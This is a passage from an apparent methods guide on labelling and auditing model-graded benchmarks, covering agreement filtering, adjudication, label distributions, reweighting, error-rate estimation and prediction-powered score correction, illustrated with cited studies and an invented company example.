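Filtering out disagreements can also remove the most useful replies. In a separate check of 400 replies, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found 33 unsafe replies that GPT-4o had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones it had labelled unsafe. A filter would delete all 48, including every unsafe reply that GPT-4o had missed.

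Filtering can remove a larger share of items from some labels than from others. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces JudiBench, a safety benchmark whose requests often come with an image. In one example, a user asks the way to the lift, but the photo shows a fire. The label is what an assistant should do: allow the request, help with a warning, ask for more information ("review"), or refuse. Two people independently labelled each of 27,819 items, which include the training data. They agreed on 85.5%, but the rate varied greatly between labels.

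| Action | Items on which at least one person chose it | Items on which both did |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 17,591 | 15,344 (87%) |
| Refuse | 4,562 | 3,213 (70%) |
| Review | 3,752 | 2,256 (60%) |
| Warn | 5,946 | 2,974 (50%) |

An agreement filter would mostly remove the intermediate cases. Only 82 of the 4,032 disagreements were between "allow" and "refuse".

Suppose the company sorts its 1,000 invented replies into five kinds. The easy and hard replies are kept at the same rates as before, so the totals are unchanged.

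| Kind of reply | Replies | Of which hard | Kept if the model and one person agree | Kept if the model and two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 400 | 20 | 352 (88%) | 330 (83%) |
| Fraud and scams | 260 | 60 | 213 (82%) | 193 (74%) |
| Hate and harassment | 200 | 90 | 150 (75%) | 128 (64%) |
| Fiction and role-play | 100 | 90 | 60 (60%) | 43 (43%) |
| Refuses, then helps | 40 | 40 | 23 (57%) | 15 (38%) |
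| All | 1,000 | 300 | 798 (80%) | 709 (71%) |

With 23 replies left in the last category, a score of 60% on it has a margin of error of 20 points. The company can still claim to test whether models recognise clear violations, but not whether they notice a refusal that turns into help, which may be the failure it most wants to catch.

A benchmark that contains only obvious hatred can hide a hate speech detector's failures on borderline cases. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tested four detectors on a set of short sentences. Three of them got at least 88% right on explicit hatred of a group, but less than 13% right on harmless sentences that negate a hateful one, such as a statement that nobody in the group deserves to die.

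### Balance between groups in HateCheck

When Röttger and colleagues removed a contested sentence, they also removed every other sentence built from the same template. They had written 3,901 sentences, most of them from 460 templates with a blank for one of seven groups, such as women, Muslims or disabled people. Five annotators labelled each sentence. On 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. Removing these and the others from their templates took out 173 sentences, including 151 on which at least four annotators had agreed with the intended label.

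The extra removals kept the groups comparable. If annotators had disputed a sentence only when it named immigrants, dropping that version alone would have left fewer sentences about immigrants, and a detector's scores for different groups would have come from different sentences. One of HateCheck's main findings was that some detectors miss more hate against certain groups, which is hard to establish without matching sentences.

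HateCheck lost up to 22 templates, or nearly 5%, and these were probably among the harder ones. The published totals imply that it lost 3.6% of its hateful sentences but 6.2% of its non-hateful ones, which include the negated sentences that detectors found so difficult. These losses are small, but HateCheck's annotators nearly always agreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.93). In the company's set, where people and the model disagree on a fifth of replies, removing whole families of related items could leave very little.

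HateCheck lost more coverage before anyone labelled a sentence. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because neither the literature nor the campaigners they interviewed agreed on when a joke is hateful. The choice is reasonable and they state it openly, but a count of removed items would not reflect it. They also published the annotations for the sentences they did remove, so other researchers can examine them.

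### Settling the label

Adjudication suits items that have a right answer when someone qualified is available to give it. If an expert labelled all 202 of the company's dropped replies correctly, the benchmark would return to 1,000 replies with its original mix. The only wrong labels left would be the 29 on which the person and the model made the same mistake.

The drawback of adjudication is that it takes more human work. In JudiBench, a lead adjudicator and a language model each proposed an answer to every disputed item. Three people who hadn't labelled the item then voted on the proposals without knowing which was the model's. Each disputed item therefore needed four more human judgements, so adjudicating 18% of the items added about 36% to the human labelling.

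If disagreements cluster around a gap in the guideline, fixing the guideline takes less work than settling items one at a time. IndicSafe's guideline, for example, counts an appropriate refusal as "safe" but also has a separate "refusal" label, so two careful people could label the same reply differently. In the company's set, one explicit rule for replies that refuse and then help might settle most of the disagreements about them. The company would have to relabel every reply the rule could affect, including those people had agreed on.

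In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) wanted example sentences that did or didn't express ideas such as ambition and envy. They rewrote their definitions of these ideas before the main labelling. Each researcher labelled a batch using both a draft definition and their own intuition. When they found they were relying on something the definition left out, they added it, and they removed features that turned out not to matter. This took two or three rounds.

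Some examples remained doubtful even with the final definitions. Four annotators could flag an example as borderline, and the team dropped those without a secure majority, which left 360 of 397 examples for ambition and 471 of 500 for envy. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 98% and 93% of the remaining examples. If it had been right on only half of the dropped examples, those figures would have been about 94% and 91%. GPT-4o later labeled thousands of unfiltered examples, so the lower figures may better reflect its accuracy there.

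#### Items on which people agree and the model doesn't

He and colleagues also had a language model label every JudiBench item independently. On 932 items, the two people agreed but the model chose a different action. He and colleagues sent these items to adjudication along with the 4,032 on which the people disagreed, although many builders would have considered the 932 settled.

The invented example shows why this can be worthwhile. Suppose two people, each as accurate as the one in the example, label all 1,000 replies blind and make independent errors within each group. They agree on 821 replies, and about 21 of those shared labels are wrong. The model disagrees with them on 112 of the 821 and is right on about 14 of those. An adjudicator who read all 112 would find about two-thirds of the shared errors, reading about eight replies for each one found. The model is also wrong on the other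 7, so nothing would draw attention to them.

People can share many more errors than they would if their errors were independent, and a third person with the same background would probably agree with them. A different label from the model takes little effort to get and is at least a reason to check the item again.

JudiBench's adjudicators sometimes chose a label that neither of the first two people had given. At least one of those two people chose "refuse" on 4,562 items, but the final label is "refuse" on 4,757, so the adjudicators must have introduced it on at least 195. The first two people may have disagreed with each other on some of these items. If the benchmark had accepted every label the two people agreed on, and limited adjudicators to the two existing labels when they disagreed, none of these items could have received its final label.

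The procedure gives language models some influence over the labels. One model selects the 932 items and another writes one of the two proposals, so an error the models share could end up in the final vote. Hiding who wrote each proposal prevents voters from deferring to the model, but it doesn't make a plausible wrong answer easier to spot.

### Items with more than one defensible answer

When an item has no single right answer, adjudication can do harm by making one person's reading look like a fact. The builder can keep such an item in several ways that avoid this.

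The simplest way to handle a contested item is to accept any answer that reliable annotators support, as the reading-comprehension benchmark SQuAD does. This works when some answers are still clearly wrong. In JudiBench, a builder could accept "warn" or "review" and still mark "allow" as an error. This approach doesn't work with two labels, because accepting both makes every answer correct. If the company did this for its 202 dropped replies, every model would be marked correct on all of them, and all the gaps between models would shrink by a fifth.

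Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, suggest another way to test an ambiguous case. The builder writes a multiple-choice question in which one answer is debatable and the others are definitely wrong, so a sound model should choose the debatable one. The company could show a model the reply about scam emails beside a refusal and ask which is more likely to violate the policy. People may agree on that even if they disagree about whether the first reply is a violation. But somebody has to write these comparisons, and they don't test how bad a reply must be before a model labels it a violation.

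A builder can also store the share of people who chose each label and score models on how closely they predict it. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the share of people who chose a label and q is the probability the model gave it. Suppose 6 of 10 people label a reply "violates". A model that gives "violates" a probability of 0.60 has a divergence of 0, while one that gives it 0.99 has a divergence of about 1.18. Ordinary accuracy would count both as right.

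This option needs many more labels. Bowman and Dahl estimate that a simple language judgement takes at least 45 seconds. Ten labels on each of the 202 contested replies would cost about $380 at the $15 an hour they assume, though policy questions probably take longer. Ten labels also give only a rough distribution. A 60% share has a margin of error of about 30 points with ten people and 10 points with a hundred.

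The label distribution also depends on who does the labelling. A model can match the pooled labels and still fail within one demographic group, as happened in the AltRA-Test experiments. Removing careless annotators can also distort the distribution, as *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) reports for spam filtering.

#### "Cannot be determined" as the right answer

Some items are contested because they lack a deciding fact, so the right answer may be that nobody can tell yet. JudiBench has a "review" label for these items. For example, if a user asks about putting out a fire with an extinguisher whose label is illegible, the assistant should find out what type it is before recommending it. About 8% of items have "review" as their final label, so a model that always asked for more information would score badly.

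Even with a definition, people find the "review" label hard to apply consistently. He et al. report a kappa of 0.82 between "warn" and "review", but that figure covers only items that both people labelled "warn" or "review". It excludes 978 items that one person labelled "review" and the other labelled "allow" or "refuse".

The label also has to describe the item, not the annotator's uncertainty. IndicSafe defines "ambiguous" as a vague, incomplete or contradictory reply, but also tells annotators to use the label when they are unsure. The label therefore mixes unclear replies with clear ones that an annotator found hard to judge. A tested model could lose a point for a correct reply because the annotator was unsure about it.

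### Separate splits and reweighting

A builder who has run out of time or money can release the contested items as a separate split, with every label that people and the model gave. This takes almost no time or money and keeps the main set's labels cleaner. It suits items where nobody has established why the labels disagree. The builder shouldn't publish an ordinary accuracy score for the split, because many of its labels are wrong and the labelling model disagrees with the person on every item. Researchers can still use the split to see where models differ, or adjudicate it later.

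Reweighting keeps only the items that pass the filter but gives each category its original share of the score. In the company's set, replies that refuse and then help fall from 4% of the benchmark to 2.9% after filtering with one person, so each remaining reply would count 1.4 times. Everyday requests rise from 40% to 44%, so each would count about 0.91 times. The company needs only the category counts from before the filter.

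The correction is incomplete if the surviving items in each category are the easier ones. For example, if a tested model is right on 90% of easy replies and 60% of hard ones, its corrected score will still be too high.

| Set of replies | True accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 81.0% |
| Filtered, without weights | 83.6% |
| Filtered, weighted by category | 82.6% |

Reweighting removes only 1.0 of the 2.6 points that the filter added. For example, it restores the share of replies about hate and harassment, but the filter has lowered the share of hard replies within that category from 45% to 34%. The company could remove the whole rise by weighting easy and hard replies separately, but a real builder doesn't know which replies are hard. Even if the builder did know, the surviving hard replies might be easier than the ones the filter removed.

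Reweighting is also unreliable when a category is nearly empty, and impossible when it is empty. If only two of the 40 replies that refuse and then help had survived, each would determine 2% of the total score, and one wrong label could change the order of two models.

Nie and colleagues' meme benchmark, MER-Bench, has a milder version of this problem. After filters for quality, duplicates, safety and suitability, it has 134 memes that express boredom, compared with 937 to 1,026 for each of the other three emotions. If a researcher gave the four emotions equal weight, each boredom meme would count 7.7 times as much as a sadness meme. Assuming that scores vary about equally within each emotion, the weighted average over all 3,117 memes would be no more precise than an average over about 1,500 memes split evenly among the emotions.

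Reweighting works best when items are lost for reasons unrelated to their difficulty, such as corrupted files, and every category keeps a reasonable number of items. It works less well when items are removed because labellers disagreed, since disagreement is usually related to difficulty.

### One correct label or a distribution of labels

The choice between these options depends partly on whether a test item should have one correct answer. Bowman and Dahl argue that test labels should be reliably correct, because a benchmark has to show whether one system is better than another. They worry about items like whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would probably say it does not, but some people, including regulators, have argued that it does.

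If a benchmark has many ambiguous items, a model can learn from the training data which answer people usually give. It may then outscore every individual person, because each person reports their own reading while the model predicts the majority's. Researchers could mistake that for superhuman understanding. Bowman and Dahl say the simplest solution is to discard ambiguous items, but they also allow distributions and multiple answers if the builder can pay for the extra labels.

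Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, has the opposite concern, that a single label discards information about how people understand language. She prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one view can be right. She accepts a majority label for whether a picture contains a bird, for example, but not for whether a comment is toxic. She thinks filtering out low-agreement items wastes data. She also notes that most papers on learning from varied labels still test their models against a single label per item, so their scores can't show whether the models predict the variation.

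Both positions treat careless mistakes as errors, so they overlap more than their emphasis suggests. But in practice, vote counts alone don't separate mistakes from legitimate readings, as the headphones and parachute items in ChaosNLI showed. A builder who keeps only the majority label may therefore discard a reasonable view, but keeping the whole distribution also preserves any mistakes in it.

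Later work tries to separate noise from signal in labels. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises earlier research for overlooking that the same set of labels can contain both. It describes a method where annotators explain their labels and a second round of judging decides which are valid. This is more informative than counting votes, but it requires at least two rounds of careful work on each item. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) tests a whole task at once, checking whether its labels behave as if there were one shared truth or consistent differences between individuals. A builder can use the result to decide whether to combine the labels or model their distribution.

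The company's question is what its policy means. It wrote the policy and can decide, so each reply should have one label, and persistent disagreement is a reason to clarify the rules. If the company wanted to know how many users would find a reply offensive, the right answer would be the distribution of users' judgments, which no expert could overrule. In both cases, Plank sensibly asks builders to release every annotator's labels, even if only for part of the data, because nobody can recover individual labels from a majority label.

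## Auditing the finished benchmark and reporting how it was made

Even if experts correctly settle every reply on which the person and the labelling model disagreed, the company's benchmark will still contain the 29 wrong labels on which the two agreed. Because nothing marks these replies as doubtful, the company has to recheck a random sample of the agreed labels to estimate how many are wrong.

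### Estimating the error rate

In round, invented figures, the person and the model agree on 800 replies and disagree on 200. Experts adjudicate all 200 disputed replies. They also draw 200 of the agreed replies at random, relabel them blind, and find that 8 of the existing labels are wrong.

| Replies | Number | Checked by experts | Found wrong | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 800 | 200 | 8 (4%) | 32 |
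| Disputed | 200 | 200 | All settled | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | | 32 (3.2%) |

The estimate weights each group by its share of the benchmark:

error rate = 0.80 × 4% + 0.20 × 0% = 3.2%

The 4% has a margin of error of 2.7 points. Multiplying both ends of its interval by 0.80 gives a range of about 1% to 5% for the whole set. If the company corrects the 8 labels, it should still expect about 24 wrong labels among the 600 agreed replies that nobody rechecked. Dividing the 8 errors by all 400 checked replies would give 2%, which is too low because the experts saw every disputed reply but only a quarter of the agreed ones.

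The calculation assumes that the experts are right. If they settled 10% of the disputed replies wrongly, the error rate would be 5.2%. If they wrongly rejected 2% of the correct labels in the sample, they would count about 12 errors instead of 8, and the estimate would rise to 4.8%. A second expert should therefore confirm each error. The experts also need to work without seeing the existing labels. If they saw them and accepted 40% of the wrong ones, as the company's checker did, they would find only about 5 errors and estimate the rate at 2%.

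A sample with no errors doesn't show that the benchmark has none. If 3% of labels are wrong, 100 random checks have almost a 5% chance of finding no errors. Finding no errors in 100 checks is therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, and in general the limit is about 3 divided by the number of checks.

An overall rate can also hide a category whose labels are often wrong. A random sample of 200 agreed replies would include only about 6 that refuse and then help. Only 23 such replies remain among the agreed ones, so the company should check them all.

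### Two audits of agreed labels

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used the same arithmetic on a real benchmark. Each of the benchmark's 12,726 items pairs a product's text with a claim about the product, such as that a laptop stand is silver, and the label records whether the text supports the claim. The process that generated the items also labelled them. Seven language models then judged each item under three prompts, giving 21 votes per item. The majority vote matched the generated label on 88.9% of items, and these went into the benchmark without a human check. An expert adjudicated the other 1,416.

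An expert checked 400 of the agreed labels and rejected 12, all from the 300 items on which some votes had differed. Unanimous items made up 41% of the agreed labels but only 25% of the sample, so the researchers reweighted the result. They estimate that 97.9% of the finished labels are correct, with an interval of 96.7% to 99.0%.

That interval is too narrow because it treats 0 errors in 100 as an error rate of exactly zero. Allowing for an error rate of up to 3% among the unanimous items lowers the bottom of the interval to about 96%. The expert also saw the majority label while checking it, which probably led to fewer rejections. A second annotator then relabelled all 400 items blind. The paper reports that this annotator would have rejected only 5 labels and that the two annotators differed on 5 items. These figures can't both be right, because if one person rejected 12 labels and the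 other 5, they differed on at least 7.

The majority vote matched the "expert" labels on 95.0% of items, with a kappa of 0.92, but the majority had already approved most of those labels, so the comparison isn't independent, as Scarinci and colleagues acknowledge. The published counts imply that the majority was right on 786 (56%) of the 1,416 items that the expert adjudicated.

Agreement between two runs of one model is even weaker evidence, as Ding and Wu (2026) note in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can trigger known security flaws in software. Ding and Wu had one model assess each of the 1,507 tasks twice with the same prompt, to find tasks whose description, patch and crash report didn't all refer to the same flaw. The runs agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the rest. Because both runs could make the same mistake, Ding and Wu also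 had people check 90 of the agreed tasks blind, which revealed 2 wrong labels.

The two errors are 2.2% of the sample of 90. The weighted error rate is lower, at 0.85%, because the errors came from groups that the sample over-represented. Two errors are too few to tell whether the error rate is very good or mediocre. Without weighting, 2 in 90 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 7.8%.

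### How many labels to check

At an error rate of 4%, the company would need about 370 checks to estimate the rate among agreed replies to within 2 percentage points. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the auditor fixes the number of checks in advance, which rules out checking until the interval is narrow enough. If the auditor looks at the results after each batch and stops when they look good, the interval will miss the true rate more often than the stated 5% of the time.

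Confidence sequences solve this problem because they are intervals that stay valid however often the auditor looks, but they are usually wider. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. To estimate the error rate to within 2 points, a simple interval needed 1,481 expert checks, while an existing confidence sequence typically needed 4,021.

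Their own method typically needed 603. It uses the errors found so far to predict where others are, has experts check mostly large groups of records whose labels are uncertain, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If the predictions are poor, the audit takes longer but the interval is still valid.

How much harm label errors do depends on the kind of error as well as the error rate. In the Kenyan data, correcting the labels cut a measure of biodiversity from 8.16 to 4.94. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the count, whereas confusing two common, related species changes little. In a benchmark, the most harmful errors are those that only some tested models share.

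A builder can measure how much label errors affect scores by rescoring the models after the audit. *LongBanana* (2026), a benchmark for generating images from several reference images, rechecked a random 5,604 of its 46,700 expert labels and corrected 3.34% of those rechecked. Further checks of labels related to these errors brought the total corrected to 1.3% of the full set. Model scores changed by 0.3 points on average and 0.9 at most, and the ranking stayed the same.

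This is reassuring, but the corrections probably fixed fewer than half of the errors. If 3.34% of all the labels were wrong, there were about 1,560 errors, but only about 610 labels (1.3%) were corrected. Reporting the random sample and the total separately, as *LongBanana* does, lets readers make this estimate.

### Correcting a score without checking every label

A company that can't afford to correct every label can still correct a tested model's score. Suppose all 1,000 replies carry only the labelling model's labels, and a tested model scores 82% against them. Experts label a random 200 blind. On those 200, the tested model scores 81% against the model's labels but 77% against the experts'. The model's labels therefore flatter it by 4 points, and the corrected score is

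82% − (81% − 77%) = 78%

The same result can also be explained by the sample's difficulty. The expert labels alone give a score of 77%. When scored against the labeling model's labels, the tested model did a point worse on this sample than on the full set, so the sample was probably slightly harder than average, and the correction adds that point back.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. It combines a few trusted labels with many predictions, and it needs no assumption about how accurate the predictions are. For an average, such as a score, survey statisticians had long used the same calculation. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended it to other quantities, including medians and regression coefficients. Their 95% interval for an average is the corrected estimate plus or minus

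1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the predictions / N)

where n is the number of trusted labels and N the number of predictions. Here a prediction is whether the model's label counts the tested model as right on a reply, and a difference arises when the expert's label gives another verdict. The last term allows for chance in the choice of the 1,000 replies, so the company can drop it if it only wants the score on this benchmark.

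Inaccurate first-pass labels leave the corrected score unbiased but make it less precise. If the labelling model is right on 85% of replies, the margin is about 5.3 points, hardly better than the 5.8 points from the 200 expert labels alone. If the model were right on 95%, the margin would be about 3.0 points. The method therefore helps most when the first-pass labels are already good, and it does little for a category that the model labels badly.

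*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with an adjustable weight that controls how much the predictions count. A weight of 0 uses only the expert labels and gives 77%, a weight of 0.5 gives 77.5%, and a weight of 1 gives 78%. With a well-chosen weight, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone.

#### What the correction requires

The expert-labelled replies have to be a random subset of the benchmark. The 200 audited replies in the first example wouldn't be enough by themselves, because they all came from the agreed group. Replies the company used to tune its prompt are also unsuitable, because they would make the measured gap too small. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which researchers use earlier results to choose the next pair of models to compare.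 Most earlier uses of the method in AI evaluation assume that the choice doesn't depend on those results.

The method treats the human labels as the truth, so they have to be trustworthy. If the experts could see the model's labels and accepted 40% of the wrong ones, the 4-point gap would shrink to about 2.4 points and the corrected score would be 79.6%. Errors shared by the experts and the labelling model don't appear in the gap.

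Each tested model also needs its own correction. The labelling model scores 100% against its own labels and would score about 85% against the experts', so its correction is 15 points. Subtracting 4 points from every model's score would leave the labelling model at 96%. Separate corrections need no new human labels, because the same 200 replies can be used for every model.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search results, where people judge single documents but the score is for the whole query, so it isn't a simple average over labelled items. Another approach is to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of mistake and use those rates to correct the score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches and notes that prediction-powered inference doesn't need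 those rates, only the average gap between the judge's labels and people's. Both approaches leave the labels themselves unchanged, so the next group to use the benchmark will have to make the correction again.

### Finding suspicious labels from models' answers

Land and Bikel look for labels that may need repair by analyzing tested models' answers with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It estimates each test taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Stronger test takers should be more likely than weaker ones to be marked right, so if they are more likely to be marked wrong on a question, its answer key may be wrong.

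In their version, the probability that a model matches the reference label is

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weak from strong models. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the label with probability c and a very strong one with probability d. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. In the second fit, stronger models match the label less often. The better this fit is compared with the first, the more suspicious the label.

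They applied this to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test how well models judge responses, and three have factual or mathematical questions. Leaving out items with no clear answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. Of the 874 items the method flagged, 81% were either wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the items it didn't flag.

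A much simpler ranking, which sorted items by how often the ten strongest models missed the reference label, did nearly as well, and 91.5% of its top 200 labels were wrong. The number of models matters more than the choice of ranking. With 57 models, 97% of the top 100 labels were wrong, compared with 71% with only 7 models.

#### Where the errors came from

Most of the errors came from mechanical rules for choosing the right answer. RM-Bench, which tests whether models rate substance above style, pairs a short version of the better response with a long version of the worse one. The shortening sometimes removed the substance. For one prompt, to write a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the supposedly better response only restates the task in one sentence, while the "worse" one contains working code. The method flagged 32% of the items it analysed in RM-Bench's hard chat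 set.

Other errors came from older benchmarks. One question from GSM8K is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The reference label is 150, but the right answer is 240, which isn't among the options in the multiple-choice version.

The third source was items without a single best answer. In one item, a carriage costs $15 for the first paid hour, and each later hour costs "twice the cost". The total for three paid hours is $75 if that means twice the first hour's cost and $105 if the cost keeps doubling. Some multiple-choice items listed the same answer twice in different formats. Checking can't produce a correct label for these items, so the builder has to rewrite or drop them.

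#### Errors that all the models share

The 95% figure depends on another language model, GPT-5.4, which decided whether a reference label was wrong after reading arguments from models that supported the label and models that opposed it. Land and Bikel reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 caught many real errors but sometimes judged a label correct when either answer was reasonable. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models, but removing it barely changed the ranking. It could still share a bias with the other strong models.

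The method can't detect a wrong label if every model agrees with it, because the item looks easy. Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer. On 27 of these, all the models disagreed with the reference label, and the researchers judged 22 of the labels wrong and 5 a matter of taste. On the other 1,658, all the models matched the label. Most of those labels are probably right, but the models' answers can't show which ones are wrong.

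In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. If a similar model had written the reference labels, some of the same errors would have been in the labels, and the nine models would have appeared to be unanimously correct on those items. The method is therefore less suitable for model-labelled benchmarks than for older ones, whose errors often came from people or mechanical rules.

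Strong models can also agree on a wrong answer when the label is correct. Six items in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, looked suspicious because weaker models guessed and stronger ones agreed on an option other than the labelled one. Land and Bikel treated the experts' labels as correct, and they warn that such a pattern is a reason to review an item, not to change its label. A builder who automatically adopted the strong models' answer could make a shared mistake the reference label.

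Known wrong labels can also help detect whether a model was trained on data that overlaps with a benchmark or tuned too closely to it. Matching wrong labels is much stronger evidence of either problem than matching correct ones, which a good model can do without having seen them. On the tests of judging responses, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched 78% of the labels flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models, so it may have one of these problems.

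### Who decides what counts as an error

The same disagreements can produce very different error rates, depending on which ones are counted as labelling errors. *MIRROR* reports 42 disagreements in its audit of 420 items. It attributes 40 to software, calls one ambiguous and counts only one as a labelling error, which gives a rate of 0.24%. Counting all 42 gives 10%.

The lower figure measures the quality of the judgements, while the higher one is closer to how often the scoring pipeline gave a result that a person would dispute. If the software misreads a model's answer, the model gets the wrong score no matter what caused the misreading. In the experiment with most of these misreadings, people and the pipeline disagreed on 35 of 220 items, or 16%.

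The researcher who had relabelled the items also classified the disagreements, in a second pass that was no longer blind. The classifications may well be right, since a misread response is often obvious. But the published agreement rates imply 43 disagreements, and the paper classifies only 42. Because it counts just one genuine error, reclassifying one more disagreement as an error would double the error rate.

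Pooling the experiments also makes the 0.24% error rate look more precise than it is. More than half of the 420 items came from one experiment. The one genuine error was among 50 items from another experiment's bank of 5,000 questions, and one error in 50 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 11%. Two other experiments had no disagreements, but they had only 25 items each, so their error rates could be similarly high. When five people labelled a separate set of 600 items, they all agreed on only 85.5%, so people vary far more than a rate of 0.24% would suggest.

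The choice of judge also affected the results of another audit. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to misclassify. Based on human labels, 36% of the images were mislabelled. Estimates from model judges ranged from 37% to 58%, even after correcting for the judges' own error rates.

A builder can reduce this dependence by giving each disagreement to someone who didn't build the benchmark and doesn't know which label came from the model. The paper should then report the number of errors of each type, so readers can decide which matter for their purpose.

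### A checklist for benchmark papers

A reader can judge most model-labelled benchmarks from seven pieces of information. The company's figures show what each might look like if one person labelled every reply blind and experts settled the disputes.

- The exact version of the labelling model, with its prompt, settings and dates. Clavié and colleagues name Gemini 3 Pro as the model that graded their music benchmark and publish the prompt, which lets others examine the instructions or try them with another model.
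- What the checkers saw, and who they were. "Human-verified" can describe anything from blind labelling by specialists to one click on an "accept" button. The company's person saw the reply and the policy but not the model's label.
- Agreement before anyone saw another labeller's answer, as a table of counts. The company can report that the person and the model matched on 798 of 1,000 replies. It can't report agreement between people, because only one person labelled the set.
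- How many labels people changed, and in which direction. When Clavié and colleagues' reviewers rejected a relevance grade of 2, they lowered it to 1 about 62% of the time and raised it to 3 about 37% of the time. The company's adjudicators overruled the model on 121 replies and the person on 81. If checkers saw the labels, a low change rate may mean only that they were inattentive, so the paper should also give results from planted errors or a blind subsample.
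- How many items the builder dropped from each category, and why. The company dropped none. With an agreement filter, it would have lost 12% of everyday requests but 43% of replies that refuse and then help.
- The size and result of the audit, including how the auditors chose the items and who classified the errors. The company's experts relabelled 200 agreed replies blind and found 8 errors, which implies that 3.2% of all labels were wrong before correction, with an interval of about 1% to 5%.
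- Every model's score with and without the contested items. The tested model that is right on 90% of easy replies and 60% of hard ones scores 80.3% on the full adjudicated set and 82.7% on the agreed replies alone. The labelling model scores 87.9% and 100%.
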